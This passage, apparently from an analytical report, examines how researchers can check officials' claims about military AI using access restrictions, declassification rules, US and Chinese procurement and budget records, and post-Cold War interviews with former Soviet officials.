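Over the past 18 months the Pentagon has made its serving officials much harder to interview. In July 2025, according to The Hill's *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events*, it stopped them from taking part in these events while its public affairs office vetted each one. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes a September memo that let the department turn down organizations it considered unprofessional, though the memo also promised to engage with institutions that disagreed with the department. Under another memo, reported by Breaking Defense, staff need approval before any official contact with Congress, so congressional aides probably hear less too.

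Reporters, whose work researchers use to check interviews, have lost access too. The Pentagon announced in October 2025 that it could revoke the passes of journalists who solicited secrets, and in some cases unclassified information, from unauthorized staff. *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026) reports that only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign the policy. A judge blocked some of the restrictions, but in July 2026 an appeals court let the Pentagon keep requiring escorts for journalists while the case continues.

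Officials also have more reason to fear being caught. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth targets news outlets, leakers* (2026) records that in August 2026 the Pentagon polygraphed about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which advises the president and the defense secretary on strategy, over reports that weapons stockpiles were running low. None failed. The month before, the Pentagon and the Justice Department had set up a joint task force to prosecute leakers.

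*Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gave 30 American academic institutions until August 31 to audit their ties to foreign entities or risk losing eligibility for funding. Some of them may now hesitate to back a project that needs a partner in Beijing. Foreign researchers have a harder time even if they come from an allied country. *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops* (Slayton, 2026) describes a classified November memo that limits American personnel's attendance at conferences and think-tank events with Canadians.

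That memo was in the newspapers within about a week of Hegseth signing it, so officials are still talking. But those who talk without permission now take a bigger risk and may be angrier than their colleagues, while those who have permission have been vetted. A researcher who interviewed ten serving officials in 2024 and ten more in 2026 might find that the second group agreed with each other much more, but that wouldn't show that the Pentagon had reached a consensus on AI. Retired officials, contractors and officers from allied countries are now relatively better sources, even though their knowledge is older or less direct.

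### Waiting for the documents

Researchers can also wait for records to be declassified. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) automatically declassifies historically valuable records at the end of the year in which they turn 25, with exceptions. Historians can sometimes see records earlier because agencies may waive the need-to-know rule for them, according to The IT Law Wiki.

In practice the wait is often longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* attributes the delay to referrals, in which each agency with an interest in a document reviews it separately. The Army took until 1992 to release an intelligence report from April 1917. The Pentagon also has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages, Lawrence reports, and in October 2026 it ordered a trial of an AI system to manage classification decisions. Federal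 News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported its rollout in November. The system might speed up releases, or it might overclassify documents as officials do, but faster.

Early releases can mislead if one person chooses them. In July 2026 Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his officials, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). Documents that a government picks to support its own account need as much checking as an interview. Under the 25-year rule, historians should get the papers behind the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 at the end of 2037, and those behind the 2026 rewrite at the end of 2051.

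## Can budgets and procurement records check what officials say?

Governments publish budgets and procurement notices decades before they open their archives. Officials also have less room to slant these documents than an interview, because they write the documents to obtain something. A purchasing office that misdescribes what it needs will probably receive the wrong thing. But most of these records describe money and equipment, and a forecaster usually wants to know how a government will use both.

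### From a wish to a weapon

A military idea usually goes through about seven steps before it affects a war, and many ideas stop partway. The steps are a strategy, a budget request, an appropriation, a request for proposals (RFP), a contract, delivery and use.

A strategy commits leaders to little, but it can be good evidence of what their subordinates will do. After Hegseth's January memorandum tied funding to the use of AI, for example, officials had a reason to buy AI whether or not they found it useful.

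In a budget request, the executive asks the legislature for money for particular items. This normally forces a trade-off, because a ministry with a spending ceiling can ask for more drones only by asking for fewer ships. The trade-off is much weaker when the ministry asks for money on top of the ceiling.

An appropriation, the money a legislature grants, shows that an ambition has support outside the agency that proposed it, but it may also reflect legislators' own aims. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested no money for the E-7A Wedgetail, a radar plane it was trying to stop buying. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Armed Services Committee still proposed $1.5 billion for it, and House appropriators proposed slightly more. If Congress funds the plane, the spending will be evidence of Congress's aims rather than the Pentagon's.

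An RFP, the notice that invites suppliers to bid, has to describe the product fairly accurately, so it is good evidence of what some office is trying to get. It may also contain details that no official would discuss. It is much weaker evidence of who would use the product, or against whom.

A contract backs an official's statement with a price, a deadline and a company that believes it can do the work. Deliveries show whether the company was right. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, promised that an initiative called Replicator would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline the military had reportedly received hundreds. Hicks may have fully intended to reach thousands, so an interviewer could have correctly judged her sincere and still been wrong about how many systems the military would receive.

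Evidence of actual use comes too late for many forecasts. In general, later steps give stronger evidence but leave forecasters less time to benefit from it.

### What China's armed forces asked suppliers for

Foreign researchers have trouble interviewing Chinese officials, so procurement notices are especially valuable for studying China. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024.

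The researchers began with a larger collection of procurement documents and used keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to identify the ones about AI. The model then translated those into English and extracted the main details. The researchers read a large share of the results themselves and selected the requests about command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. During their analysis, they checked the translations against the Chinese text.

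They checked some of the model's translations and extracted details by hand, but they give no error rate. Mistakes in the first step would be especially hard to notice because nobody reads the documents the model wrongly throws out. Their definition of AI also includes collecting data and buying hardware that could support AI, so 9,000 requests does not mean 9,000 AI systems.

Many of the requests were for help finding things. The PLA wanted software to recognize submarines from sonar data, improve how torpedoes home in on targets, and calculate satellite orbits. It also wanted to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once, at distances of more than 200 miles.

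Other requests concerned persuasion, discipline and security. One was for a deepfake system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and could swap faces in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. A tool for inspecting phones was supposed to search payment records for signs of gambling, perhaps by the PLA's own soldiers. One security system was to include more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

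The requests on targeting are the most relevant to whether weapons will choose human targets. American doctrine divides targeting into finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's requests dealt with finding, fixing and tracking, and a few with assessing damage. A military would need these tools just as much whether or not it wanted a person to approve every strike. The researchers left most requests about robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers, which may contain better evidence.

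Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is running many cheap experiments and doesn't expect much from any one of them. The short deadlines fit that reading. The lack of major weapons is less informative, because the PLA probably buys missiles and warships from state arms companies through channels that outsiders can't see. The researchers think the PLA publishes the smaller requests partly to reach commercial firms that have never worked with it. Public notices therefore have an access bias too, because they overrepresent whatever the PLA wants from new suppliers.

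China says it "always advocates the peaceful use of outer space," yet the PLA's procurement requests include several algorithms to detect and track satellites. The researchers see this as more support for warnings about China's offensive ambitions in space. They point out, however, that the Chinese word for "target" can mean an object to be detected, and that some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI. The requests make the official claim somewhat less believable, but they are compatible with a purely defensive program, since any country with satellites needs to know where other satellites are.

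The researchers didn't count requests by task or technique, because many gave too little detail and others fit several categories. They report an emphasis on countering American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. That impression comes from reading a great many requests and may well be right, but readers can't tell whether submarine detection made up 2% of the requests or 20%, or whether it grew between 2023 and 2024, which a forecaster would particularly want to know.

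Readers can't look up the documents either, because they are no longer online and the researchers considered them too sensitive to cite individually, though the researchers invite people with questions to contact them. Readers have to trust the researchers' selection and summaries, which makes the study a bit like one based on anonymous interviews. The study also can't show whether any of the products worked or whether units adopted them.

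In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), an earlier study from the same center, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined contracts that the PLA awarded in 2020. They found 343 related to AI, sorted them by purpose, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A contract is stronger evidence than a request because it means that the PLA found a supplier and agreed to pay. But these contracts are mostly of historical interest, since they predate the wide use of language models.

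The difference between the 343 contracts and the 9,000 requests does not mean that Chinese interest in military AI grew 26-fold, because the two studies covered different kinds of documents over periods of different lengths and selected them in different ways. A fairer comparison would apply one definition to the same kind of notice in both periods.

Publishing this kind of work can also make it harder to repeat. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on public Chinese data, including some from the Georgetown center, had prompted Beijing to restrict foreigners' access to databases. The PLA kept publishing procurement requests after that, perhaps because it needed them to reach new suppliers.

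### The money for American autonomous weapons

The American push for autonomous weapons is easier to follow, because officials have to ask Congress for the money in public. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is at the center of this push, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as the replacement for Replicator. According to DefenseScoop (2026), officials had been "tight-lipped" about what the group was doing, even as they asked to raise its budget from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion.

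Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, where it competed for money with ships, aircraft and salaries. The other $53.6 billion, about 98%, was part of $350 billion that the Pentagon wanted Congress to provide through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority. The party in power then doesn't need the other party's votes, but its own members have to agree.

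The split is poor evidence that the Pentagon was willing to give up only $1 billion of other spending for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon also put about 90% of its request for PAC-3 interceptors, which Patriot batteries fire at incoming missiles, into reconciliation, during a war in which it badly needed missiles. Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said the department had used reconciliation for one-time increases and to get more flexibility about when to commit the money. The split is better evidence that the money might never arrive.

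The size of the request is also misleading. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment," so the roughly 240-fold increase over 2026 compares one year's money with several years' worth. The overview divides the money as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems for use in the air, on and under the sea, and on the ground
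- $14.4 billion for defenses against other people's drones, including protection for more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of modular containers
- $4.5 billion for software and testing so that autonomous systems can work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and other support

Just over half would go to logistics and to stopping enemy drones. None of the categories separates a drone that a soldier steers by video from one that picks its own targets, and further details are classified. The request is very useful for forecasting how many drones the United States will have, but it contains very little about what those drones may do without a person.

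In June, senators responsible for appropriations were already casting doubt on another reconciliation bill for defense (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). A few days later, Emil Michael said that if the bill failed, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on low-cost drones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). By about August, three congressional committees had each backed exactly the $1 billion in the regular budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would also limit the group's funds, along with Hegseth's travel money, until the Pentagon delivers overdue reports.

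On October 14 Hegseth again asked for money, saying the Pentagon needed about $50 billion in reconciliation funds to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions. Oliverio (2026) notes in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that it is unclear whether this was the same money as the $53.6 billion. Adding the two would give about $104 billion, which may be nearly twice what the Pentagon wanted.

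In November Senate appropriators released their own draft. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, spread across the military services, and $2 billion more for a task force on defending against drones. The Pentagon had wanted $53.6 billion through reconciliation, and the committee moved $3 billion of that, about 6%, into the regular budget. Including the task force's money raises the share to only about 9%.

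Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported that the committee also cut the request for Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense program. But it moved more than half of the Golden Dome money, $9.4 billion of about $17.5 billion, into the regular budget. The senators evidently found missile defense easier to support than autonomous warfare at the proposed scale, or thought it had a greater need for steady funding.

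The Senate Appropriations Committee objected mostly to the method of funding. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it argues that companies invest in factories when they can expect orders every year, and that one-time money undermines this. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated (legally committed) only half of the money from it. The law gave national defense about $152 billion, so an analyst who assumed that all the money granted had been spent would have greatly overestimated spending.

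By November 23, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, was saying that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026). Congress still hadn't settled regular appropriations for fiscal year 2027, which had begun on October 1. The table shows the status of the funding at that time.

| Stage | Money for autonomous warfare |
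|---|---|
| Announced | About $50 billion, Hegseth's October figure, which may overlap with the request |
| Requested for 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion, all but $1 billion of it through reconciliation |
| Proposed by committees | $1 billion in three bills, and an extra $3 billion in the Senate appropriators' draft |
| Granted | $225.9 million for 2026, and nothing final for 2027 |
| Spent | Unclear, since officials have said little about the group's work |

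The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is at an even earlier stage. When Hegseth announced it in September, he set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare for it. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported that the command would combine buying weapons with using them, so that engineers could adapt drones to what operators learned in combat. The November 30 memo, which Vincent obtained, set deadlines of December 31 for conferring with Congress about the command's powers and January 7 for sending the president a nominee to lead it.

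Hegseth has also told the military services to create new career fields for robotics. This is decent evidence that he is serious, because it commits the Pentagon to much more than a speech about millions of drones does. The services have to persuade people to build their careers around autonomy, and a later secretary would find the change awkward to reverse.

The records are therefore consistent with what Hegseth says he wants. He has asked for the money repeatedly and reorganized offices to use it. But the records should lower a forecaster's estimate of his chances of succeeding by his target date. An interviewer who spoke only to Project Agincourt's staff in October would probably have understood the plan accurately but been far too confident in its schedule.

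### Where the records mislead

AI is hard to find in the American budget because it has no single line. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) explains that headquarters buy most of their planning software out of operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. In June 2026 the White House ordered rapid adoption of AI, but the $87.6 billion in emergency funding it requested from Congress later that month included no dedicated money for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy," with no detail. An analyst who searched the request for AI could easily have concluded that the White House wasn't serious about adopting AI.

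Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to military headquarters, and he discloses that it has a commercial interest in this funding. He is probably right about which accounts pay for software, since he would know where his customers' money comes from, but his claim that shortages threaten to stall the strategy deserves more suspicion.

The Pentagon has had trouble listing its AI projects. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had identified at least 685 as of April 2021, not counting classified work. The auditors also found that the Pentagon had no complete plan for finishing its inventory. An official who gave an interviewer a confident total at the time was probably relying on an incomplete list.

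Congress's own researchers sometimes can't trace the money either. The Pentagon reported requesting $13.5 billion for defenses against hypersonic missiles, but the Congressional Research Service couldn't fully match that total to lines in the budget. Money from the 2025 reconciliation law is even harder to follow, because the law funded broad purposes without the usual document linking each sum to an account.

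Budgets reveal less about classified programs. The 2027 request publicly lists $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence," but only people with the right clearance can see the details. Other programs may be hidden inside larger accounts with uninformative names, as the Manhattan Project was when Senator Truman found its spending but did not learn its purpose.

Budget labels change with fashion. An office that wants money in 2026 has an incentive to describe a database as AI, and Hegseth's rule about funding adds to it. The Pentagon's "Drone Dominance" label covers shipping containers as well as drones. The Congressional Research Service lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal," while the Department of War lists $46 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure," and it is unclear how much the two overlap. Analysts can safely compare totals across years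 only if they have checked that the label covers the same things in each year.

Purchases may reflect the wishes of sellers, agencies or legislators more than any national plan. In the Soviet Union, arms makers pushed for weapons that the military had not asked for. American companies lobby Congress, and members of Congress protect factories in their districts. A small PLA request might come from one laboratory with money left at the end of the year, and the PLA's leaders may never have heard of the request. The overall pattern across 9,000 requests is more informative than any single document, but it still combines the wishes of many offices, which the leadership may not share.

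A government could also plant false procurement notices to mislead foreign analysts. On a large scale, this would harm its own purchasing, because real companies would waste effort on bids and stop trusting it. Leaving out sensitive requests would do less harm, so it is more likely.

The hardest problem is that buying a system doesn't settle how people will use it. Purchase records wouldn't have shown that an Australian headquarters used its new system mainly to brief the commander. The Pentagon was still arguing over what it could do with Claude months after buying access to it. A software update can also turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't, and the change may never appear in a budget.

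### Matching claims to records

Before an interview, a researcher can list the claims an official is likely to make and work out what records would exist if each were true. The table gives some common claims.

| Official claim | Record that would support it | Record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "A person approves every strike." | Specifications for software that waits for an operator, and courses that train people to refuse a bad target | Requests for weapons that find and attack new targets after losing contact with the operator |
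| "Autonomous weapons are a priority." | Money in the regular budget, with cuts elsewhere to pay for it | Money only in bills that are unlikely to pass |
| "We have no such program." | Very little, since a secret program may leave no public records | A request or contract for its components |
| "The system is in service." | Orders for maintenance, spare parts and operator training | Another request for a prototype that does the same job |
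| "Our military AI is defensive." | Purchases that only help at home, such as fixed sensors around bases | Purchases that are mostly useful for attacking another country |
| "The new command will open in October 2027." | A law creating it, a commander and money in the 2028 budget | None of these by the summer of 2027 |

The claim about approving strikes matters most, but it is the hardest to check because specifications for weapons software are rarely public. If an official denies that a program exists, a contract for one of its components can seriously weaken the denial, but finding no contract should barely strengthen it.

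Records also make interviews better. An official who can't discuss a weapon may be able to explain a published budget line, such as why half of a drone program's budget goes to logistics and defense, and the answer might reveal what kind of war the planners expect. Asking about the budget also tests how much the official knows, since someone who has never heard of a program's largest item probably knows less about the program than their title implies.

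Some claims can't be checked yet but soon can be. Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to open on October 1, 2027, the first day of fiscal year 2028, so the president's budget request for that year ought to include money for it. The request is legally due in early February 2027, although the fiscal 2027 request didn't arrive until April. The 2028 request will also test what Michael said in June. If Congress provides little money for drones through reconciliation and the Pentagon then asks for fewer conventional weapons to buy them, the Pentagon will have given up something it values. If the request instead protects conventional weapons and again leaves drones to a special bill, forecasters should give less weight to similar promises from the same officials.

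## What did former Soviet officials reveal about misread intentions?

For most of the Cold War, American analysts couldn't ask Soviet officials what they meant to do with their nuclear weapons, so they inferred it largely from the missiles the Soviet Union built and the articles its generals published. From 1990, as the Soviet state was collapsing, John Hines could ask the officials themselves. He had served as a US Army officer in Germany, trained as a Soviet specialist and spent much of the 1980s in Washington arguing about Soviet strategy.

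Hines's employer, the contractor BDM, did the research for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American military strength with that of rivals. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) gave the office their conclusions and the interview records in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) explained at more length why he thought American analysts had gone wrong. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) first made the Pentagon report public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

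### How Hines questioned them

The records cover 22 Soviet officials and analysts. Some had planned wars on the General Staff or served in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based nuclear missiles. Others had designed missiles or advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the arms industry. In the last three months of 1991, Hines also interviewed seven Americans, including the former defense secretaries Harold Brown and James Schlesinger. He compared both sets of answers with declassified American intelligence estimates from 1976 and 1983.

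He asked everyone the same questions where he could and tried to see each person alone. He avoided repeating what others had told him, except to provoke someone who wouldn't talk, and then he didn't name the source. His subjects came from rival institutions, so loyalty to one office couldn't explain an answer they all gave. He re-interviewed the best-informed subjects over three or four years and repeated some questions.

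Hines also checked the answers against two written sources. One was a set of lectures from the General Staff's academy, which an Afghan colonel who studied there from 1973 to 1975 copied down, largely word for word, and later gave to the Americans. The other was *Military Thought*, a journal that the Soviet government kept mostly classified until the Soviet Union ended. Both are good evidence of official doctrine, but they contain much less about why leaders bought particular missiles or how they would have behaved in a crisis. Hines repeatedly asked for access to the Central Committee and defense ministry archives but never got anything useful. Documents from after 1963 stayed almost entirely closed.

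His controls often failed. In 1990 and 1991 many officials were afraid to be alone with a foreigner, so they came in groups, and Hines used these meetings to arrange private ones. Many disliked tape recorders, so much of the record comes from his notes or what he remembered afterward. Two of his witnesses, Vitalii Kataev of the Central Committee's defense industry department and the missile designer Viktor Surikov, also explained to him who had mattered in the Soviet system and arranged several key interviews.

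About half the pages of interviews in the thesis come from two men: General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the General Staff's three-volume guide to strategy, and Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modeled wars in Europe for military intelligence. They may well have been the best people to ask, but a reader who sees "Soviet sources" in a summary should check how many there were.

Hines counted his own surprise at some answers as a form of validation. Surprise does suggest that he hadn't led the witness toward the answer he expected, but a false answer can also be surprising.

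### Which Soviet intentions the Americans misread

Hines thought the Americans had the basics right. Most analysts believed that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war, would try to keep a war in Europe conventional for as long as possible, and were seeking nuclear superiority. The interviews supported all three beliefs. The analysts who had thought Moscow accepted parity were too trusting.

The mistakes more often exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness. In 1976 the director of the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, see secret intelligence and write a rival estimate. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders believed that "nuclear war could be fought and won." According to the interviews, the leaders' own specialists had been telling them the opposite. Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the main missile research institute, said he had told the defense minister in 1968 that the Soviet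 Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. Tsygichko described modeling from the early 1970s in which firing 2% of the nuclear weapons available in the theater stopped all military operations for days. The General Staff accepted this finding, but the Central Committee rejected it and ordered new battlefield nuclear weapons.

Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev that a simulated American strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. When they gave him a real button and asked him to order a retaliatory strike, he turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise up to 1990. The account relies on one man's memory twenty years after the event, but it fits what others said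 about the leaders' dread of nuclear war.

The Soviet Union officially threatened a massive response to any nuclear attack, however small. Kataev repeated this to Hines in June 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Hines, who had known him for two years, didn't accept the answer and asked what the five men who decided such things would really have done if three American missiles had hit remote bases in Siberia and the Far East. After a long pause, Kataev, who had worked close to those men for 18 years, answered, "I just don't know." The five men may have had no intention for an attack of this kind that interviews could discover.

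Hines blamed the American errors on bad reasoning more than on missing facts. Analysts quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as if they were still policy in the 1980s. They often assumed Soviet leaders all agreed, so they treated signs of disagreement as propaganda. Some argued about the Soviet Union when their real dispute was about what weapons the United States should buy. A senior American strategist admitted to Hines he had been keen to portray the Soviets as ready to fight a nuclear war partly because he was frustrated with Americans who refused to think about one.

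Translation worsened the misreading on both sides. American estimates attributed a doctrine of "war-fighting" to Soviet strategists, but Russian had no such term, and some translators had translated the ordinary word for war that way. Soviet translators used a word meaning "frightening" for American deterrence and one meaning "restraint" for their own, so American speeches intended to reassure Moscow sounded like threats.

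Hines had a stake in this dispute. In the early 1980s he argued that the Soviets hoped to win in Europe with conventional forces while their nuclear missiles deterred NATO from using its own. Intelligence managers who disagreed cut his briefing to the Joint Chiefs of Staff to twelve minutes and told him to answer questions with "yes" or "no" if possible. Ten years later he published a study that largely vindicated him. He was probably right, since Danilevich and another general, Gelii Batenin, described that plan in detail, but his judgment of which analysts had been foolish deserves some caution.

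He also found that senior American officials had understood Soviet aims better than the analysts had. Most of the evidence for this comes from those officials, who spoke in late 1991, when they already knew that the war had never happened.

### Why both sides expected the other to strike first

Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. They pointed to accurate missiles carrying several warheads each, to American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet command centers with little warning, and to NATO's refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first.

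They also pointed to the American silos, where the error arose because the two sides measured damage differently. In the mid-1960s Soviet engineers buried explosives near test silos to simulate nuclear ground bursts. They found that a burst within a kilometer would probably jam the door or damage the missile badly enough to prevent a timely launch. By their models, an air burst was only 15 to 25% as effective. American planners counted a silo as destroyed only if satellite images could show that the missile would never fly, and they thought air bursts were the best way to break open the doors.

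Soviet satellite photographs showed that American missile silos had thin covers and were fairly close together. By Soviet standards, the missiles could not have survived an attack and been used to retaliate, so the General Staff concluded that they must be meant for a first strike.

The Americans made a similar mistake. Soviet missiles initially took 20 to 30 minutes to launch after an order, but only about one minute by the mid-1970s. Many Americans took this as preparation for a first strike. The interviewees said the main purpose was to launch the missiles before American warheads hit them. The improvement was ambiguous, though, because a fast launch also helps a state that plans to strike as soon as it sees its enemy preparing to.

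Former Soviet officials had a reason to stress their fear of an American attack, since it makes their own buildup look defensive. But the Soviet Union also spent heavily on stronger silos and on ways to launch after losing its leaders, which would have made less sense if it hadn't expected to be attacked. The fear also had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya point out that the American nuclear war plan that remained influential until the mid-1970s included an option to strike first on unequivocal warning of an attack. That is different from planning an unprovoked attack, but a Soviet general couldn't tell from a photograph of a silo which one the Americans planned.

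### Who wanted so many missiles

Analysts who counted Soviet missiles usually assumed that the armed forces had decided how many they needed. The interviewees said that the defense industry had made many of these decisions. The industry's ministries, its allies in the Central Committee, and the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production, controlled most of the technical expertise and wanted to keep factories running.

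Dmitri Ustinov ran the arms industry for decades before becoming defense minister in 1976. Kataev recalled a factory director asking Ustinov to take a few dozen extra missiles. When Ustinov asked what the military would do with them, the director asked how else he would feed his workers, and Ustinov took the missiles. Another official proposed cutting the number of missile types to two or three, but Ustinov refused because it would cause unemployment. General Nikolai Kravets said the country had 12 types of intercontinental missile at once. One colonel complained that the army had received thousands of tanks nobody had ordered.

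Soldiers had strong reasons to blame the industry, and several had hated working under Ustinov. General Makhmut Gareev said that when Ustinov was appointed, the military realized it had "been taken over by the enemy." Kataev's testimony is stronger evidence than theirs because he had worked for the department that protected the factories.

A country's weapons purchases can mislead analysts about its intentions. American analysts noticed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than silos. Some interpreted the extras as a reserve for reloading silos during a long nuclear war, and the 1983 estimate projected the reserve's size. But a Soviet specialist wrote in 1991 that the missiles in storage were ten times what alert duty required, partly because industry had delivered missiles that the defense ministry never ordered.

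Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in 1983 thought there was a 30% chance that Moscow was planning a long nuclear war. The analyst thinks a large stock of spare missiles would be 80% likely with such a plan and 10% likely without one. Finding the stock raises the estimate to about 77%. If factories overproduce so readily that the stock would be 60% likely even without a plan, the estimate rises only to about 36%. The stock was still good evidence of capability, because the missiles were real and dangerous either way.

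Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment and had paid for the research, wrote in a September 1995 memo that he was not entirely satisfied with the report and that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. Burr and Savranskaya take the memo to mean that Marshall doubted that industrialists had set the size of the missile force.

The interviews provide some support for his doubts. In 1966 defense ministry officials opposed strengthening the silos because the same money would buy 72 more launchers. At a leadership meeting near Yalta in July 1969, most of the military men favored a missile with six warheads over a better protected one with four. Ustinov, the industrialist, preferred the better protected missile. Brezhnev couldn't choose, so the country built both. Soviet leaders also admitted to wanting superiority. An analyst could have correctly inferred that from the missile count,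 but would have been wrong to infer that Moscow expected to win a nuclear war.

The Yalta meeting also produced a formal decision that Soviet missiles should be able to survive an attack and strike back. The defense minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to strike first with as many missiles as possible. When an official brought the decision to his country house for signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for hours. He eventually signed but delayed stronger silos and mobile missiles for years. American analysts who thought Soviet leaders favored a first strike were fairly accurate about Grechko but wrongly took his view to be the whole government's.

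Soviet analysts also misjudged American industry. Sergei Blagovolin, a Moscow economist, told Hines and colleagues that a study he worked on around 1971 had estimated that American factories could produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of starting to mobilize. Officials used the estimate to justify Soviet arms programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Blagovolin later concluded that the buildup had helped ruin the Soviet economy.

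### Where the witnesses contradicted each other

The clearest conflict concerned Dead Hand, an automatic trigger for the Soviet Union's command missiles. These rockets could fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. In a crisis, the leaders would first have to switch Dead Hand on. If sensors then detected the light, shock or radiation of a nuclear attack, the command missiles would launch even if every leader was dead. A person would still have made a decision, as a commander does when launching an autonomous weapon, but before knowing whether an attack was coming.

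Hines heard from four well-placed men about whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed the trigger.

| Witness | His account | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been in charge of control systems for the Strategic Rocket Forces | It was in place in December 1992 | He was telling an American that a first strike would be futile |
| Kataev, of the Central Committee | It was deployed and still in place in 1993 | He had taken part in Korobushin's interview |
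| Danilevich, of the General Staff | The Soviets explored the idea but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable | He specialized in strategy rather than control systems |
| Surikov, who said he and his subordinates had designed it | The military rejected it, and it "was never realized" | He might not have known of another version |

Surikov added that the general who had advised rejecting it was Korobushin, who had himself told Hines, with some anger, that it existed. Surikov's account is believable partly because designers don't usually boast of failed projects, but Korobushin's job should have made him the best informed of the four.

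Korobushin and Kataev are not quite independent witnesses, since both spoke in Kataev's office six months before Kataev gave his own account. Kataev did know details missing from the record of Korobushin's interview. But at one point Hines asked him only whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, and his answer, "definitely," could refer to the command missiles without the trigger.

Hines concluded that the Soviets had very probably deployed the command missiles and had designed the trigger, and perhaps tested a prototype. He couldn't tell whether they had deployed the trigger. Burr and Savranskaya cite later work by Steven Zaloga and Bruce Blair for the view that it did become operational. Either way, the project is good evidence that Soviet planners doubted their leaders would survive to order a counterattack, or would decide on one in time.

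Hines resolved another conflict in the testimony. Korobushin said the Soviet military had never studied small nuclear strikes, even in theory, but Danilevich said the General Staff had examined many such options, including one with six missiles aimed at Europe and two at the United States. Hines asked a third general, Iurii Kirshin, which man was more likely to know. Kirshin explained that the rocket forces carried out orders without seeing the most sensitive scenarios, which a small group inside the General Staff developed. Korobushin was therefore probably being honest about what he knew.

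Soviet officials also disagreed about how close war had seemed in the early 1980s. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had defected, reported that Moscow had feared an imminent attack. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, deputy chief and then chief of the General Staff in those years, dismissed this as self-serving and said nobody had thought war was imminent. Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, could not recall a tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis. The two men's accounts may be compatible, since staff can be tense and work long hours without expecting war soon. But they also spoke in different circumstances, Akhromeev in the Kremlin in February 1991 as adviser to the Soviet president, and Batenin in Virginia in August 1993.

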